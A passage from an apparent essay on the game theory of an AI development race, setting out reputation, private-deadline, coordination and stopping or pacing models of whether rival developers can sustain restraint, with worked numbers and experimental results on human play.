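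Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke ran an experiment with private numbers of this kind in *Time to Defect* (2007). They showed that their game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both players always defect, and another in which they cooperate until the round each believes to be the last. Many players kept cooperating beyond the round given by their own number. This fits the cooperative equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the players reasoned this way, because people also cooperate in experiments where everyone knows the last round.

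### How little doubt is enough?

The game theorist Abraham Neyman proved in *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) that a far smaller departure from common knowledge is enough. In his game the departure is small in three senses:

1. The players are certain of the number of rounds, T, to within a fixed margin. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the margin was a single round.
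2. With probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, they know T exactly. They also know that they both know it, and so on, for about εT layers.
3. T deviates from its average by an exponentially small amount.

If T is 1,000 and ε is 1 percent, the players almost always know the exact length and have about ten layers of knowledge about each other's knowledge of it, but unraveling the game back to round 1 takes nearly a thousand layers. Neyman showed that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can then approximate almost any pattern of play that gives each side at least what it could secure alone.

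The intuition is easier to see in a model from *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024). Two partners each know privately when they will leave, and the partnership ends when the first one does. In each round a partner can work, which takes effort but benefits the other by more than it burdens the one working. A partner won't work in its last round, but it has a reason to work in the round before if the other probably expects to stay longer, because the other will then keep working for one more round. When the leaving dates are independent, cooperation survives under the same condition as when nobody knows any dates.

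If the dates probably coincide, this reasoning breaks down, because a partner in its second-to-last round expects the other to stop next round whatever happens. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, simple trigger strategies fail once the chance of a shared date reaches one half. But Salmi proved that cooperation is still possible unless the dates are certain to coincide, as long as the game is expected to last long enough. Near the end, each partner stops with some probability in each round, so the longer a partner keeps cooperating, the less likely it seems that its time is nearly up.

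One of Salmi's variants is closer to AI. A single event ends the game for both sides, and each side independently has some chance of learning its date in advance. With the same cost and benefit, a player that knows the date is willing to work only if the other is at least one third likely to work both in this round and in the next. We can count backwards from that condition to find how long before the end an informed player starts to waver:

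| Chance that the other side knows the date | Rounds of wavering before the last one |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4 |
| 99% | 8 |
| 99.9% | 12 |

Making a rival ten times less likely to be ignorant of the end date shortens full cooperation by only about four rounds. A developer could therefore be almost sure that its rival knows the date and still have a reason to cooperate for most of a long game.

Neyman and Salmi prove only that cooperative equilibria exist, and racing from the first round is still an equilibrium. Their results depend on long games, but AI development might have only a few rounds.

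Salmi says the result could fail if the players' dates become increasingly synchronised, or if the players learn each other's dates by waiting. That seems quite possible in AI, where developers watch the same benchmarks, hire each other's staff and sometimes steal each other's work. If AI began to do most AI research at one company, its competitors might soon see the same in their own laboratories. Developers would then become less uncertain about what their rivals know, just when cooperation depended on that uncertainty.

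### When each side has its own view of the danger

Private information can also prevent cooperation that common knowledge would have supported. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014) examines an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which neither player knows how patient the other is. A patient player may still defect if it fears that the other is impatient, or that the other thinks it is impatient. A chance that the game will end after any given round reduces the value of future cooperation, just as impatience does, so private forecasts of the end should cause the same problem.

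With the developers' payoffs, suppose A is fully patient and thinks B will either follow grim trigger or race from the start. If A puts the hazard at 10 percent per round, it should start with restraint even if there is only a 6 percent chance that B will follow grim trigger. At 40 percent, A should start with restraint only if it thinks B is at least as likely to follow grim trigger as to race. Joint restraint is an equilibrium at either hazard if both developers are known to accept that figure, but at 40 percent a moderate doubt about B would make A race.

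So a developer with a reassuring forecast might race because it thinks its rival has an alarming one. Developers could easily make this mistake, since the forecasts of AGI described earlier differ by decades. Comparing their forecasts would help, provided they turned out to agree on a low hazard.

### When only one developer sees the end coming

In Salmi's first model, each partner knows its own leaving date, and AI developers could have similar private knowledge. If developer A can tell when its next model will be decisive, while developer B knows only the chance that each round will be the last, A shows restraint until the last round and then races while B is still holding back.

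B knows that this may happen and must decide whether restraint is still worthwhile. Suppose the prize gap is 100, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues, and there is no shared cost. A country that races alone in the last round has an 80 percent chance of winning instead of 50, so B expects to lose 30 when the end comes. Before then, joint restraint gives B 2 more per round than joint racing would. If m is the average number of rounds before the last one, (1 − h)/h, continued restraint is worth 2m − 30 more to B than joint racing.

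By racing now, B avoids the loss of 30 if this is the last round. If it isn't, B gains 2 at once and forfeits 2m − 30. Restraint pays if

m(2m − 32) ≥ 30,

which requires m to be at least 16.9, or a hazard of at most 5.6 percent. When neither side could see the end coming, the limit was 18.5 percent. The same calculation without the prize lowers the limit only from 50 to 36 percent. A private view of the end does much more damage when the last round decides who wins.

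A can easily keep the agreement until then. If it raced one round early, it would gain 2 but alert B, and so lose the 30 it could expect from surprise. Good behaviour is therefore rational for A even if it plans to race later, so it should not reassure B.

Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, saw players use an information advantage in this way. They let 384 participants choose whether to learn how many rounds they would play, with everyone knowing that the number lay between 7 and 17. The share of cooperative choices changed as follows at the end:

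| Who knew the length | Second-to-last round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | 38% | 14% |
| One player | 29% | 18% |
| Neither player | 33% | 30% |

In the mixed pairs, the players who knew the length cooperated significantly less in the last round than their partners. When neither player knew the length, cooperation didn't drop suddenly at the end, but it seems to have declined earlier. These pairs started out more cooperative than informed pairs and fell behind after the fourth round, before the game could have ended, though the gap in the middle rounds wasn't statistically significant. Their total earnings weren't significantly different either. Only 22 percent of participants chose not to know the length, and few pairs had two players who made that choice.

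A rival in B's position would ask to see more of A's work. But if B learned the date too, and each knew that the other knew it, backward induction could start again. Salmi suggests that an organisation facing a break-up might do better to tell its members privately than to announce it to everyone at once. In an AI race, this advice conflicts with the need to detect breaches, because inspectors who can see whether a developer is racing can probably also see how close it is to winning.

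### A rival that might really mean it

A developer may also be unsure of its rival's motives. Suppose A thinks there is a small chance, q, that B is a committed reciprocator. A committed reciprocator plays tit-for-tat, starting with restraint and then copying whatever A did in the previous round. Otherwise, B is an ordinary self-interested developer. Both know how many rounds there will be.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that this small doubt is enough to bring back cooperation for most of a long game. With the developers' payoffs, the argument goes like this:

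1. If B races after A has held back, it reveals that it isn't a reciprocator. The ordinary backward argument then applies, and both race until the end.
2. A can test B by holding back until B races, and racing from then on. With n rounds left, a reciprocator would give A 2n more than joint racing. An ordinary B could cost A at most 1. So A expects to gain at least 2qn − 1, which grows with the number of rounds.
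3. An ordinary B can imitate the reciprocator. Its total will then be within 5 of A's, so what it can expect also grows with the number of rounds.
4. If B reveals itself by racing, it gains at most 4 over joint racing and nothing afterwards. When enough rounds are left, imitation is worth more.

By this argument, B is certain to imitate as long as more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain. That threshold is 14 rounds if q is 50 percent, 62 if it is 10 percent and 602 if it is 1 percent. The number of rounds in which anybody races stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts.

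This is stronger than the results on private deadlines, because the limit holds in every sequential equilibrium. (A sequential equilibrium is similar to a subgame-perfect one, but also requires players to have sensible beliefs about what they can't observe.) The reputation model therefore rules out racing from start to finish in a long enough game. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in an experiment in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

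Kreps and his co-authors pointed out that the limits are loose. In one case their formula allows ten rounds of racing where there should be only one. Cooperation is possible even in a short game if the doubt is large enough. Suppose the committed type uses grim trigger instead of tit-for-tat. In the five-round game, a 43 percent chance that B is this type is enough for A to hold back until the last round, and for an ordinary B to hold back until the second-to-last.

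Sixty-two rounds take more than ten years if AI developers need two months to notice and answer a breach, and less than two and a half years if they need two weeks. With q at 10 percent, the theorem guarantees cooperation only while more than 62 rounds remain. Cooperation may continue after that, but the theorem no longer ensures it.

### Does everyone have to be fooled?

Cooperation can last even if A has no doubt about B's motives. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which A knows that B is self-interested, but B isn't sure that A knows. B keeps imitating a reciprocator in the hope that A is deceived, and A pretends to be deceived because it gains from the cooperation too. The result is the same if B knows that A knows, but A isn't sure of this. As long as it isn't common knowledge that B is self-interested, both can rationally cooperate until near the end.

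This could apply to companies that say they would slow down if others did. Cooperation could still begin even if their competitors don't believe them. But by the same argument, a record of restraint is poor evidence of good intentions. While many rounds remain, an ordinary developer and a committed one behave identically, so A can't tell from years of good conduct which kind B is, and finds out only when little time is left.

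A committed reciprocator is also an odd player, since it keeps to its rule even when another choice would serve it better. Kreps and his co-authors therefore considered a rational rival whose different payoffs make it prefer matching restraint to exploiting it, as a developer might if it cared enough about safety. If each side thinks there is a small chance that the other is like this, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. Racing from the start may also be an equilibrium, so this version shows only that cooperation is possible.

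Cooperation also fails completely if only one side's motives are in doubt. Suppose A is known to be self-interested, and only B may have the cooperative payoffs. A will race in the last round. Even a cooperative B doesn't want to hold back alone, so it will race too, and the usual reasoning backward from the end rules out cooperation in every earlier round. In this model, one company's reputation for caution isn't enough, because that company must also believe its rival might be cautious.

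### Rivals who don't calculate to the end

Developers might also hold back because they don't optimise perfectly. In Roy Radner's epsilon equilibrium for the hundred-round game, they only had to ignore a gain of 2 from racing in the last round. With a prize gap of 100, the same move would gain them 30, and with a gap of 10,000 it would gain them 3,000, which hardly anyone would overlook.

Limited memory has a similar effect. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumed that players can use only strategies up to a certain complexity. A strategy too simple to count all the rounds can't single out the last one for betrayal. AI developers have enough staff to keep count, though they may have trouble recognising the final stage when it comes. If they do recognise it, perhaps because AI has taken over most of their research, they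 don't need to have counted the earlier rounds.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) uses a different restriction. A player follows grim trigger with the same probability at every point in the game, so it can become less reliable but can't save its defections for the end. A small lapse is then about equally likely in every round. Over H rounds, lapses would bring a gain of T − R in each of them, H(T − R) altogether. Punishment would last H − 1 rounds after a lapse in the first round, H − 2 after one in the second and none after one in the last, which adds up to H(H − 1)/2 rounds at a cost of R − P each. Full cooperation holds if

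(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

With the developers' payoffs, three rounds are enough, even if both know that the third is the last. If the last round carried a prize gap of 100, nine would be needed. The restriction may describe a company whose safety rules bind its staff every day and can't easily be dropped for one week. But the company's leaders can still decide to rewrite the rules when the prize is close, and the restriction excludes that possibility.

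### A good reputation when everything is at stake

In the reputation model, a large final prize can make a developer more willing to hold back in the round before it. Suppose developers A and B both know which round is last, and B may be committed to grim trigger, which means it holds back, even in the last round, as long as A has always done so. If the last round has ordinary payoffs, A holds back in the second-to-last round when the chance that B is committed is at least one third, but if the last round carries a prize gap of 100, a chance of about 3.4 percent is enough.

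A larger prize makes early restraint easier here because A gains more by keeping B's trust until the last round and then betraying it. If B is committed, A gives up 2 by holding back now and gains 30 by racing alone in the last round. If B is ordinary, A loses only 1 by holding back. So the larger the prize, the less likely B has to be committed for A to hold back now.

Under this kind of cooperation, both developers may behave well for years, but A is certain to race in the last round, and so is B unless it is committed. If the last stage is also the most dangerous, the agreement fails at the point where it matters most. Salmi's conclusion that payoffs approach those of full cooperation has the same weakness. It holds because one bad round counts for little in a long game, and it would fail if that round contained most of the value.

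Even the early restraint requires A to believe that B might hold back when the main prize is at stake. If A expects B to reciprocate in ordinary rounds but race for the prize, A has no reason to wait, and cooperation unravels as before. A needs to see only a small chance that B will hold back, but the chance that any company or government would pass up a decisive advantage may be even smaller, and it probably falls as the advantage grows.

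If head starts lasted, A would have no reason left to wait. So far, A's chance of winning has depended only on who is racing in the last round. If racing alone one round earlier gave A the same 80 percent chance of the prize, even after B responded, A could take the extra 2 now and keep its advantage. It would then race before the last round even against a rival it knew to be committed.

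## Can the danger of the last stage hold cooperation together?

The backward argument starts from a last round in which each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. But the last stage of AI development may also be the most dangerous. If racing through it could destroy both developers, each might prefer to hold back as long as the other did too. The last stage would then be a coordination game, in which joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria. In that case, the developers could keep an agreement even if they knew exactly when the last stage would come.

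### A last stage with a good and a bad outcome

Suppose that A and B play four ordinary rounds with the usual payoffs, and then a last stage with these:

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back in the last stage, A gets 6 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing.

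The developers can use the bad outcome as a threat. They agree to hold back throughout, but if either ever races, both race from then on, including in the last stage. If A races in round 4, it gets 5 and then 1, a total of 6, compared with 9 for keeping the agreement. If it races in round 1, it gets a total of 9 instead of 18. The threat is credible because a developer that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. It works even when the date and both developers' rationality are common knowledge. It also works for impatient developers. As in the endless game, a δ of one half is enough, however many ordinary rounds come first.

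Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a general result of this kind. Under weak conditions, a long enough game with a known end has equilibria that approximate any feasible average payoffs above what each player can secure alone. The main condition is that a single round, played on its own, has more than one equilibrium, and that each player prefers one of them to another. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition because it has only one equilibrium.

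In their later synthesis, Benoît and Krishna treat every repeated game as a series of ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game" of any form. Cooperation is possible if the end-game contains a large enough threat. In a game like the developers', the threatened loss only has to exceed the gain from one breach, and here the loss is 5 and the gain is 2. The threat doesn't have to grow with the length of the game, because a developer that cheats early also loses its rival's cooperation in the remaining ordinary rounds.

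Players can build such an end-game themselves. In one example, two partners play a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating gains 3, and they pay into a joint bank account that will hold 8 at the end. Each then names a way to divide the money, and they receive it only if they both name the same division. If neither has cheated, they split it equally. If one has cheated, the other gets everything, so the cheater gains 3 but loses a share worth 4.

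With more than two players, one player who cares how the game ends can be enough to sustain cooperation. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) gives an example with three players, of whom only the third has two different equilibrium payoffs in a single round. The threat of the lower payoff can make the third player act against its immediate interest shortly before the end. This changes what the second player can win or lose in those rounds, so the second player can be threatened too, and then the first in the same way. Without discounting, this chain of threats reaches the second player only in games of at least five rounds, and the first only in games of at least 19. In every equilibrium, a player that no such chain reaches gets the payoff of a single round. A handful of AI generations might be too few rounds for a long chain.

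### Would they punish each other at the end?

Suppose A races in round 4. Both developers now face the last stage, where the agreement requires them to race, which gives them 1 each. They could instead talk it over, agree to forget the breach and get 6 each. If A expects this, it loses nothing by racing in round 4.

Benoît and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, studied which equilibria survive renegotiation. As the game gets longer, the surviving payoffs either shrink to a single point or form a connected part of the efficient frontier, where no player can gain unless another loses. So renegotiation doesn't always destroy cooperation. A punishment is less likely to be renegotiated if it rewards the player who carries it out. In the bank account example, the honest partner gets all 8 after a breach, so they have no reason to forgive.

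The two developers have no such punishment. If they always renegotiate, they will race through all four ordinary rounds and then hold back in the last stage, when the danger is greatest. This reverses the pattern in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, where good behaviour lasted for years and failed at the end. The reversed pattern would be much better for AI if most of the danger did lie in the last stage, though developers that had raced for years would have to slow down just when it mattered.

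Some evidence suggests that people respond to a second equilibrium. In *Voluntary Cooperation Based on Equilibrium Retribution*, Bruttel, Güth and colleagues (2009) added one to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which made cooperation in every round but the last an equilibrium outcome. The added equilibrium raised cooperation only if it was strict, meaning that a player who alone deviated from it would lose something rather than break even. *Can subgame perfect equilibrium threats foster cooperation?* (2013) reports the same finding. Both equilibria of the developers' last stage are strict, since a developer that alone deviates from either loses 1.

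### How dangerous does the last stage have to be?

The model by Abraham and colleagues shows when the arrival of AGI would be a stage of this kind. With A and B again standing for the winner's and the loser's payoffs, and x for a restrained country's chance of beating a racing rival, a country that races alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but brings the shared cost c on both. Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium if

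c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Joint racing is always an equilibrium, because a country whose rival is racing bears c whatever it does. Suppose that A is 11, B is 1 and x is 0.2, so that racing alone is worth 3 before the cost:

| What happens when AGI arrives | Shared cost of 2 | Shared cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races alone | 7 for the racer, 1 for the other | 4 for the racer, −2 for the other |
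| Both race | 4 each | 1 each |

A cost of 2 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, and they will race. A cost of 5 gives them a coordination game.

The expected harm depends on how likely a disaster is as well as how bad it would be. If racing adds ten percentage points to the chance of disaster, countries will hold back in the last round only if a disaster would harm each of them by more than three times the gap between winning and losing. People who fear extinction may think this condition is easily met, but a government that regards losing the race as nearly as bad as a catastrophe would disagree.

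Meeting the condition makes restraint possible, but each country still has to trust the other. Suppose that Country 1 thinks Country 2 will hold back with probability s. Holding back itself then saves it c with probability s, and costs it the improved chance at the prize either way. It should hold back if

s ≥ (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

With a cost of 5, s must be at least 60 percent. With a prize gap of 100 and a cost of 40, it must be at least 75 percent. Cooperation therefore requires almost complete trust when the danger only just outweighs the prize. Abraham and colleagues argue that even if the United States and China agreed about the danger, they would need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments.

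### When the last mover wants to stop

In the coordination game, backward induction leaves both outcomes open. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a race in which backward induction rules out racing beyond a certain point. Two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for ever. The risk depends only on how advanced the leading technology is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

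Each firm compares how fast its profits grow if it keeps going with how likely a disaster is. In one example, two firms compete for shares of a growing market. When the firms are level, progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.8. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches 0.8 at a technology level of about 3.5.

The proof that neither firm goes beyond 3.5 works backwards:

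1. Suppose that one firm has stopped at or before 3.5, and the other gets there alone. Going on would add less to its profits than it would lose through the risk of disaster, so it stops.
2. Suppose that both are still going at 3.5. If A stops, B sees this, is now alone, and stops as well. A can therefore bring about a joint stop by itself.
3. If A goes on instead, the best it can hope for is that B's technology stays where it is. Even then, A would do worse than by stopping. So A stops.

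In the five-round game, early restraint was pointless because each firm was certain its rival would race at the end. Here each firm can stop safely because it is certain its rival will then stop too. With more than two firms, each one that stops leaves one fewer still racing, until the last firm is alone and also prefers to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh also prove that the leading technology always gets at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had made no progress, which is about 1.9 in this example. Between that level and 3.5, each firm would rather the other stopped first. They may stop at different times below 3.5, or together at 3.5.

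The threshold is the level at which the danger outweighs further profit, but firms can face a lot of danger before they reach it. In the example, the cumulative chance of disaster is 44 percent by level 1.9 and 78 percent by level 3.5. These numbers illustrate the model and aren't estimates for AI. But in the model, even if firms would stop at the threshold as the theory predicts, disaster can be more likely than not before they reach it.

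The result also requires stopping to be permanent. If firms could restart, a firm that stopped could not be sure that the other would stay stopped, and Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could keep a race going beyond the threshold. Such threats could also hold firms to an earlier stop. AI developers can usually restart a training programme unless they have dismantled the means to run it.

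### When nobody notices the stop

Step 2 of the proof assumes that B sees immediately that A has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the news arrives after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival and is still exposed to disaster.

To see what this costs, consider a race that is already past the threshold. One firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate of α and lowers its rival's at a rate of β. The disaster rate is constant at λ, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of r. Fudenberg and Koh use an α of 0.5, a β of 0.25, a λ of 1 and an r of 0.1. If the unit of time is a year, a disaster rate of 1 means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. For each unit of current profit, a firm can expect the following:

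| What the firms do | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| It stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |

Stopping first risks 0.44 for the chance of gaining 8.82. Racing for ever can be an equilibrium only if the average detection lag is at least

(λ − α + β)/(rα),

which is 15 years with these numbers. That is surprisingly long. The joint stop is so valuable that even a small chance of the rival noticing in time makes a lone stop worthwhile. With a disaster rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the limit falls to seven years, because racing is then a better alternative.

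When detection is slower than the limit, racing to certain disaster is one equilibrium, though the firms could still coordinate on stopping. When detection is faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but they may still go somewhat too far because each would like to keep advancing until it learns that the other has given up. If detection is fast enough, the maximum overshoot is roughly proportional to the lag.

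### When the rival may never stop

The 15-year limit assumes that each firm is certain its rival will stop once it hears the news. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that think their rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. In AI, such a rival could be a government that doesn't believe in the danger or would accept any risk to win. The possibility that a rival can't be influenced makes cooperation harder, whereas in the reputation model a small chance that the rival was a committed reciprocator supported it.

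There are two ways to stop. One firm can go first and hope that the other follows, or both can stop on an agreed date. With an average lag of two years and the same numbers as before, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

| Chance that the rival is rational | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Under 9% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
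| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or race until disaster |
| Over 17% | Stopping together is an equilibrium, and racing until disaster becomes unlikely |

In the middle zone, neither firm will stop first, but each will stop if it expects the other to stop at the same time. Above 17 percent, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise probably keep racing. This limits the probability that two rational firms race until disaster to at most 24 percent when each thinks the other is 30 percent likely to be rational, and at most 4 percent when each thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be.

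The firms need so little trust only because the danger is extreme. If the disaster rate is 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas show that every equilibrium leads to ruin unless the rival is at least 38 percent likely to be rational.

Faster detection makes stopping first safer, since a rational rival follows sooner. But it also increases the temptation to cheat on an agreed date. A firm could keep racing until it had confirmed that its rival had stopped, and the shorter the wait, the less it loses by doing so. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive, the firms can still stop on an agreed date. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, waiting for confirmation is too tempting, and both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Below 7 months, stopping first is worthwhile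 and cooperation becomes possible again.

This problem differs from the one Tan described, where monitoring near the end could reveal that a rival was about to win. In this example, faster detection can do harm only in a narrow range of beliefs, when each firm thinks the other is between about 7 and 12 percent likely to be rational. At a disaster rate of 0.6, the range is about 34 to 42 percent. Outside these ranges, better monitoring either helps or changes nothing. Within them, avoiding this harm would require very fast inspectors or a way of stopping that didn't let either firm wait for the other.

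### Slowing down to a safe pace

When AI developers talk about restraint, they mostly mean a slower pace, which they could later change. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore lets two firms choose any speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster can occur only while the more capable firm is ahead of the threshold. If both firms stay exactly level with it, which the paper calls pacing, they run no risk.

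Profits again grow with a firm's own capability at a rate of α and shrink with its rival's at a rate of β. Suppose that the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety. Starting level with safety, and for each unit of current profit, permanent joint pacing is worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

to each firm, and permanent joint racing is worth

1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Racing makes profits grow faster, but it also adds the disaster rate to firms' discount rate. Pacing is at least as good as racing if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

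A higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm whose rival races no matter what. If λ is above it, the firm does better by slowing down for a while when it is in the lead, because the safe interval is worth more than the lead it gives up. The cutoff uses α instead of α − β because a firm that slows down alone loses its own growth while its rival keeps growing.

With an α of 2, a β of 1 and a g of 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

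| Disaster rate when AI is ahead of safety | Chance of disaster in a year | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Under 39% | Racing, but no permanent pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | 39% to 63% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Over 63% | Pacing, but no unconditional racing |

These results apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. The middle region has the same structure as the coordination game. Both firms prefer pacing there (except at the lower cutoff, where they are indifferent), but neither can bring it about alone.

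The cutoffs look high because an α of 2 means that a year of racing multiplies a firm's profits by more than seven if its rival stands still. Slower growth or faster safety research would lower both. With a g of 0.9, for example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, or about a 10 and an 18 percent chance of disaster in a year. The gap between racing speed and safe speed is then small, so a firm gives up little by pacing. Patience never makes pacing harder in this model, whereas it could in the models where the winner gained a permanent prize.

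Pacing also has to begin early enough. Suppose the disaster rate is 0.9 and the firms are very impatient, discounting future profits at the rate of 3 a year that Fudenberg and Koh use in several examples. If two equally advanced firms are already so far ahead of safety that it would need more than about six and a half weeks to catch up, they prefer racing to waiting. An agreement that both would have kept from the start may therefore be impossible to begin later, even though the danger is the same.

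Firms can also use grim trigger to punish each other for past behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the disaster rate never exceeds the higher cutoff, permanent pacing can be an equilibrium outcome exactly when each firm prefers it to joint racing at every point. The punishment is credible because racing is then each firm's best response to a racing rival. With the profits used here, this condition gives the same lower cutoff of 0.5, so the threat of punishment doesn't make pacing possible for less dangerous technology.

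The condition has no term like the payoff of 5 that a developer got by racing alone in the ordinary game. Firms in this model see a change of speed and respond to it immediately, so a cheater gains nothing before its rival reacts. In practice a developer would gain something, because it can keep a new AI model to itself.

### How long can a model stay hidden?

Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, L. A new model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only a time L after the firm has built it. A firm can therefore race unnoticed for that long. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if its rival races from then on.

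The longest lag that still permits pacing is the one at which the value of such a breach equals the value of pacing. With a constant disaster rate, a discount rate of 3 and the other numbers as before, solving that equation gives:

| Disaster rate | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | About 1 month |
| 0.75 | About 3 months |
| 0.9 | About 7 months |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

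So a moderately dangerous technology requires much faster disclosure than a very dangerous one. Beyond the limit, joint pacing can't even be a Nash equilibrium, and below it, joint racing is still an equilibrium. At a disaster rate of 1 or more, each firm finds pacing worthwhile without any threat, so it doesn't need to know what its rival is hiding.

Lags of a few months are realistic, since Google went more than seven months between large models in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

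Firms need to detect different things in the two papers' models. In the stopping model, a firm needs its rival to learn quickly that the firm has stopped, while in the pacing model, a firm needs to learn quickly that its rival has sped up. The first is easier to achieve, because a firm that has stopped has good reason to prove it, whereas one that has sped up will try to hide it.

### Where the danger stops helping

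These models have only two firms. The proof for the stopping game extends to more firms if everyone sees every stop immediately, but each added rival makes it less certain that all of them will stop, and the race continues if even one does not. Suppose a firm would stop first only if it were at least 17 percent sure that all its rivals would follow. With four rivals whose types are independent, it would have to be about 65 percent sure of each.

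The firms in the model also agree on how dangerous the technology is. In the example with a threshold of 3.5, a firm that thought the disaster rate was half as high would go on to about 5.2. If a more worried rival's estimate were right, the chance of getting from 3.5 to 5.2 without a disaster would be only 14 percent. The worried firm could stop, but that wouldn't persuade the other to stop too. For the worried firm, an honest disagreement has much the same effect as a crazy rival, at least for a while. Real AI developers' estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of two.

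Stopping must also remove the danger. Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that stays dangerous after everybody has stopped. A firm then bears the existing risk whatever it does, and compares its profits only with the additional risk that further progress would create. The condition for stopping becomes

profit growth ≤ λ′/(r + λ),

where λ′ is the rate at which the disaster rate itself is rising. In the same example, the right-hand side never exceeds 0.4 and profits grow at 0.8, so the danger never gives the firms a reason to stop. A higher level of danger makes this worse, because firms that will probably be ruined anyway have little left to protect. In the pacing model, a paused technology can remain dangerous for a while, but safety research always catches up in the end. If it didn't, pausing would lose most of its value.

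Another assumption is that a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm that expected to lose only half its value would behave roughly like one that thought a disaster half as likely, and would also race to about 5.2. A firm might expect this if a bailout or limited liability shifted part of the loss to others, and Abraham and colleagues mention that one country may be better able than another to shift the risks onto others. The firms are also assumed to care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted the harm to society as well.

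Finally, neither of their models contains a decisive advantage. Profits rise smoothly with technology, and the leader never eliminates its rival. Suppose that in the stopping game a firm could win for good by getting half a unit beyond the threshold of 3.5, with a risk of disaster on the way of about 36 percent. A firm left alone at 3.5 would accept that risk if winning raised its profits by two thirds, a modest gain for a decisive advantage. Its rival would foresee this and could no longer end the race by stopping first. The same happens in the simple game at the start. If a lone racer in the last stage got 7 instead of 5, joint racing would again be the only equilibrium of that stage, and restraint would unravel from there back to round 1.

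## What do people and AI models do as the end approaches?

Whether each side keeps holding back often depends on what it expects the other to do. Those expectations can't be worked out from the payoffs alone, but experiments can at least show how people behave. Two economists played the first trial of the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and many students have since played repeated versions for small sums of money. More recently, researchers have recast the game as a race between technology companies and had language models play it too.

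### Known and random endings

People might cooperate more when the end is uncertain simply because such games often last longer. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested this by comparing games with the same average length. His 390 players were undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played by computer with a new anonymous partner in each game. In half of the sessions, one participant rolled a die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. The chance of another round was either one half or three quarters, which gives an average of two or four rounds. In the other sessions, everyone knew that the game would last exactly two or four rounds. After three games of practice, the players cooperated at these rates:

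| How the game ended | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By die, four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| After exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| By die, two rounds on average | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| After exactly two rounds | 13% | 7% | | |

Players in both kinds of four-round game could expect the same number of rounds at the start, but those who knew which round was last cooperated less in round 1. By round 4 the gap had doubled to 24 percentage points. Only 11 percent cooperated in a known fourth and last round, close to the rate of about 10 percent in single-round games. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round, which is roughly right for the last round but much less accurate for the first, when a third of the players cooperated.

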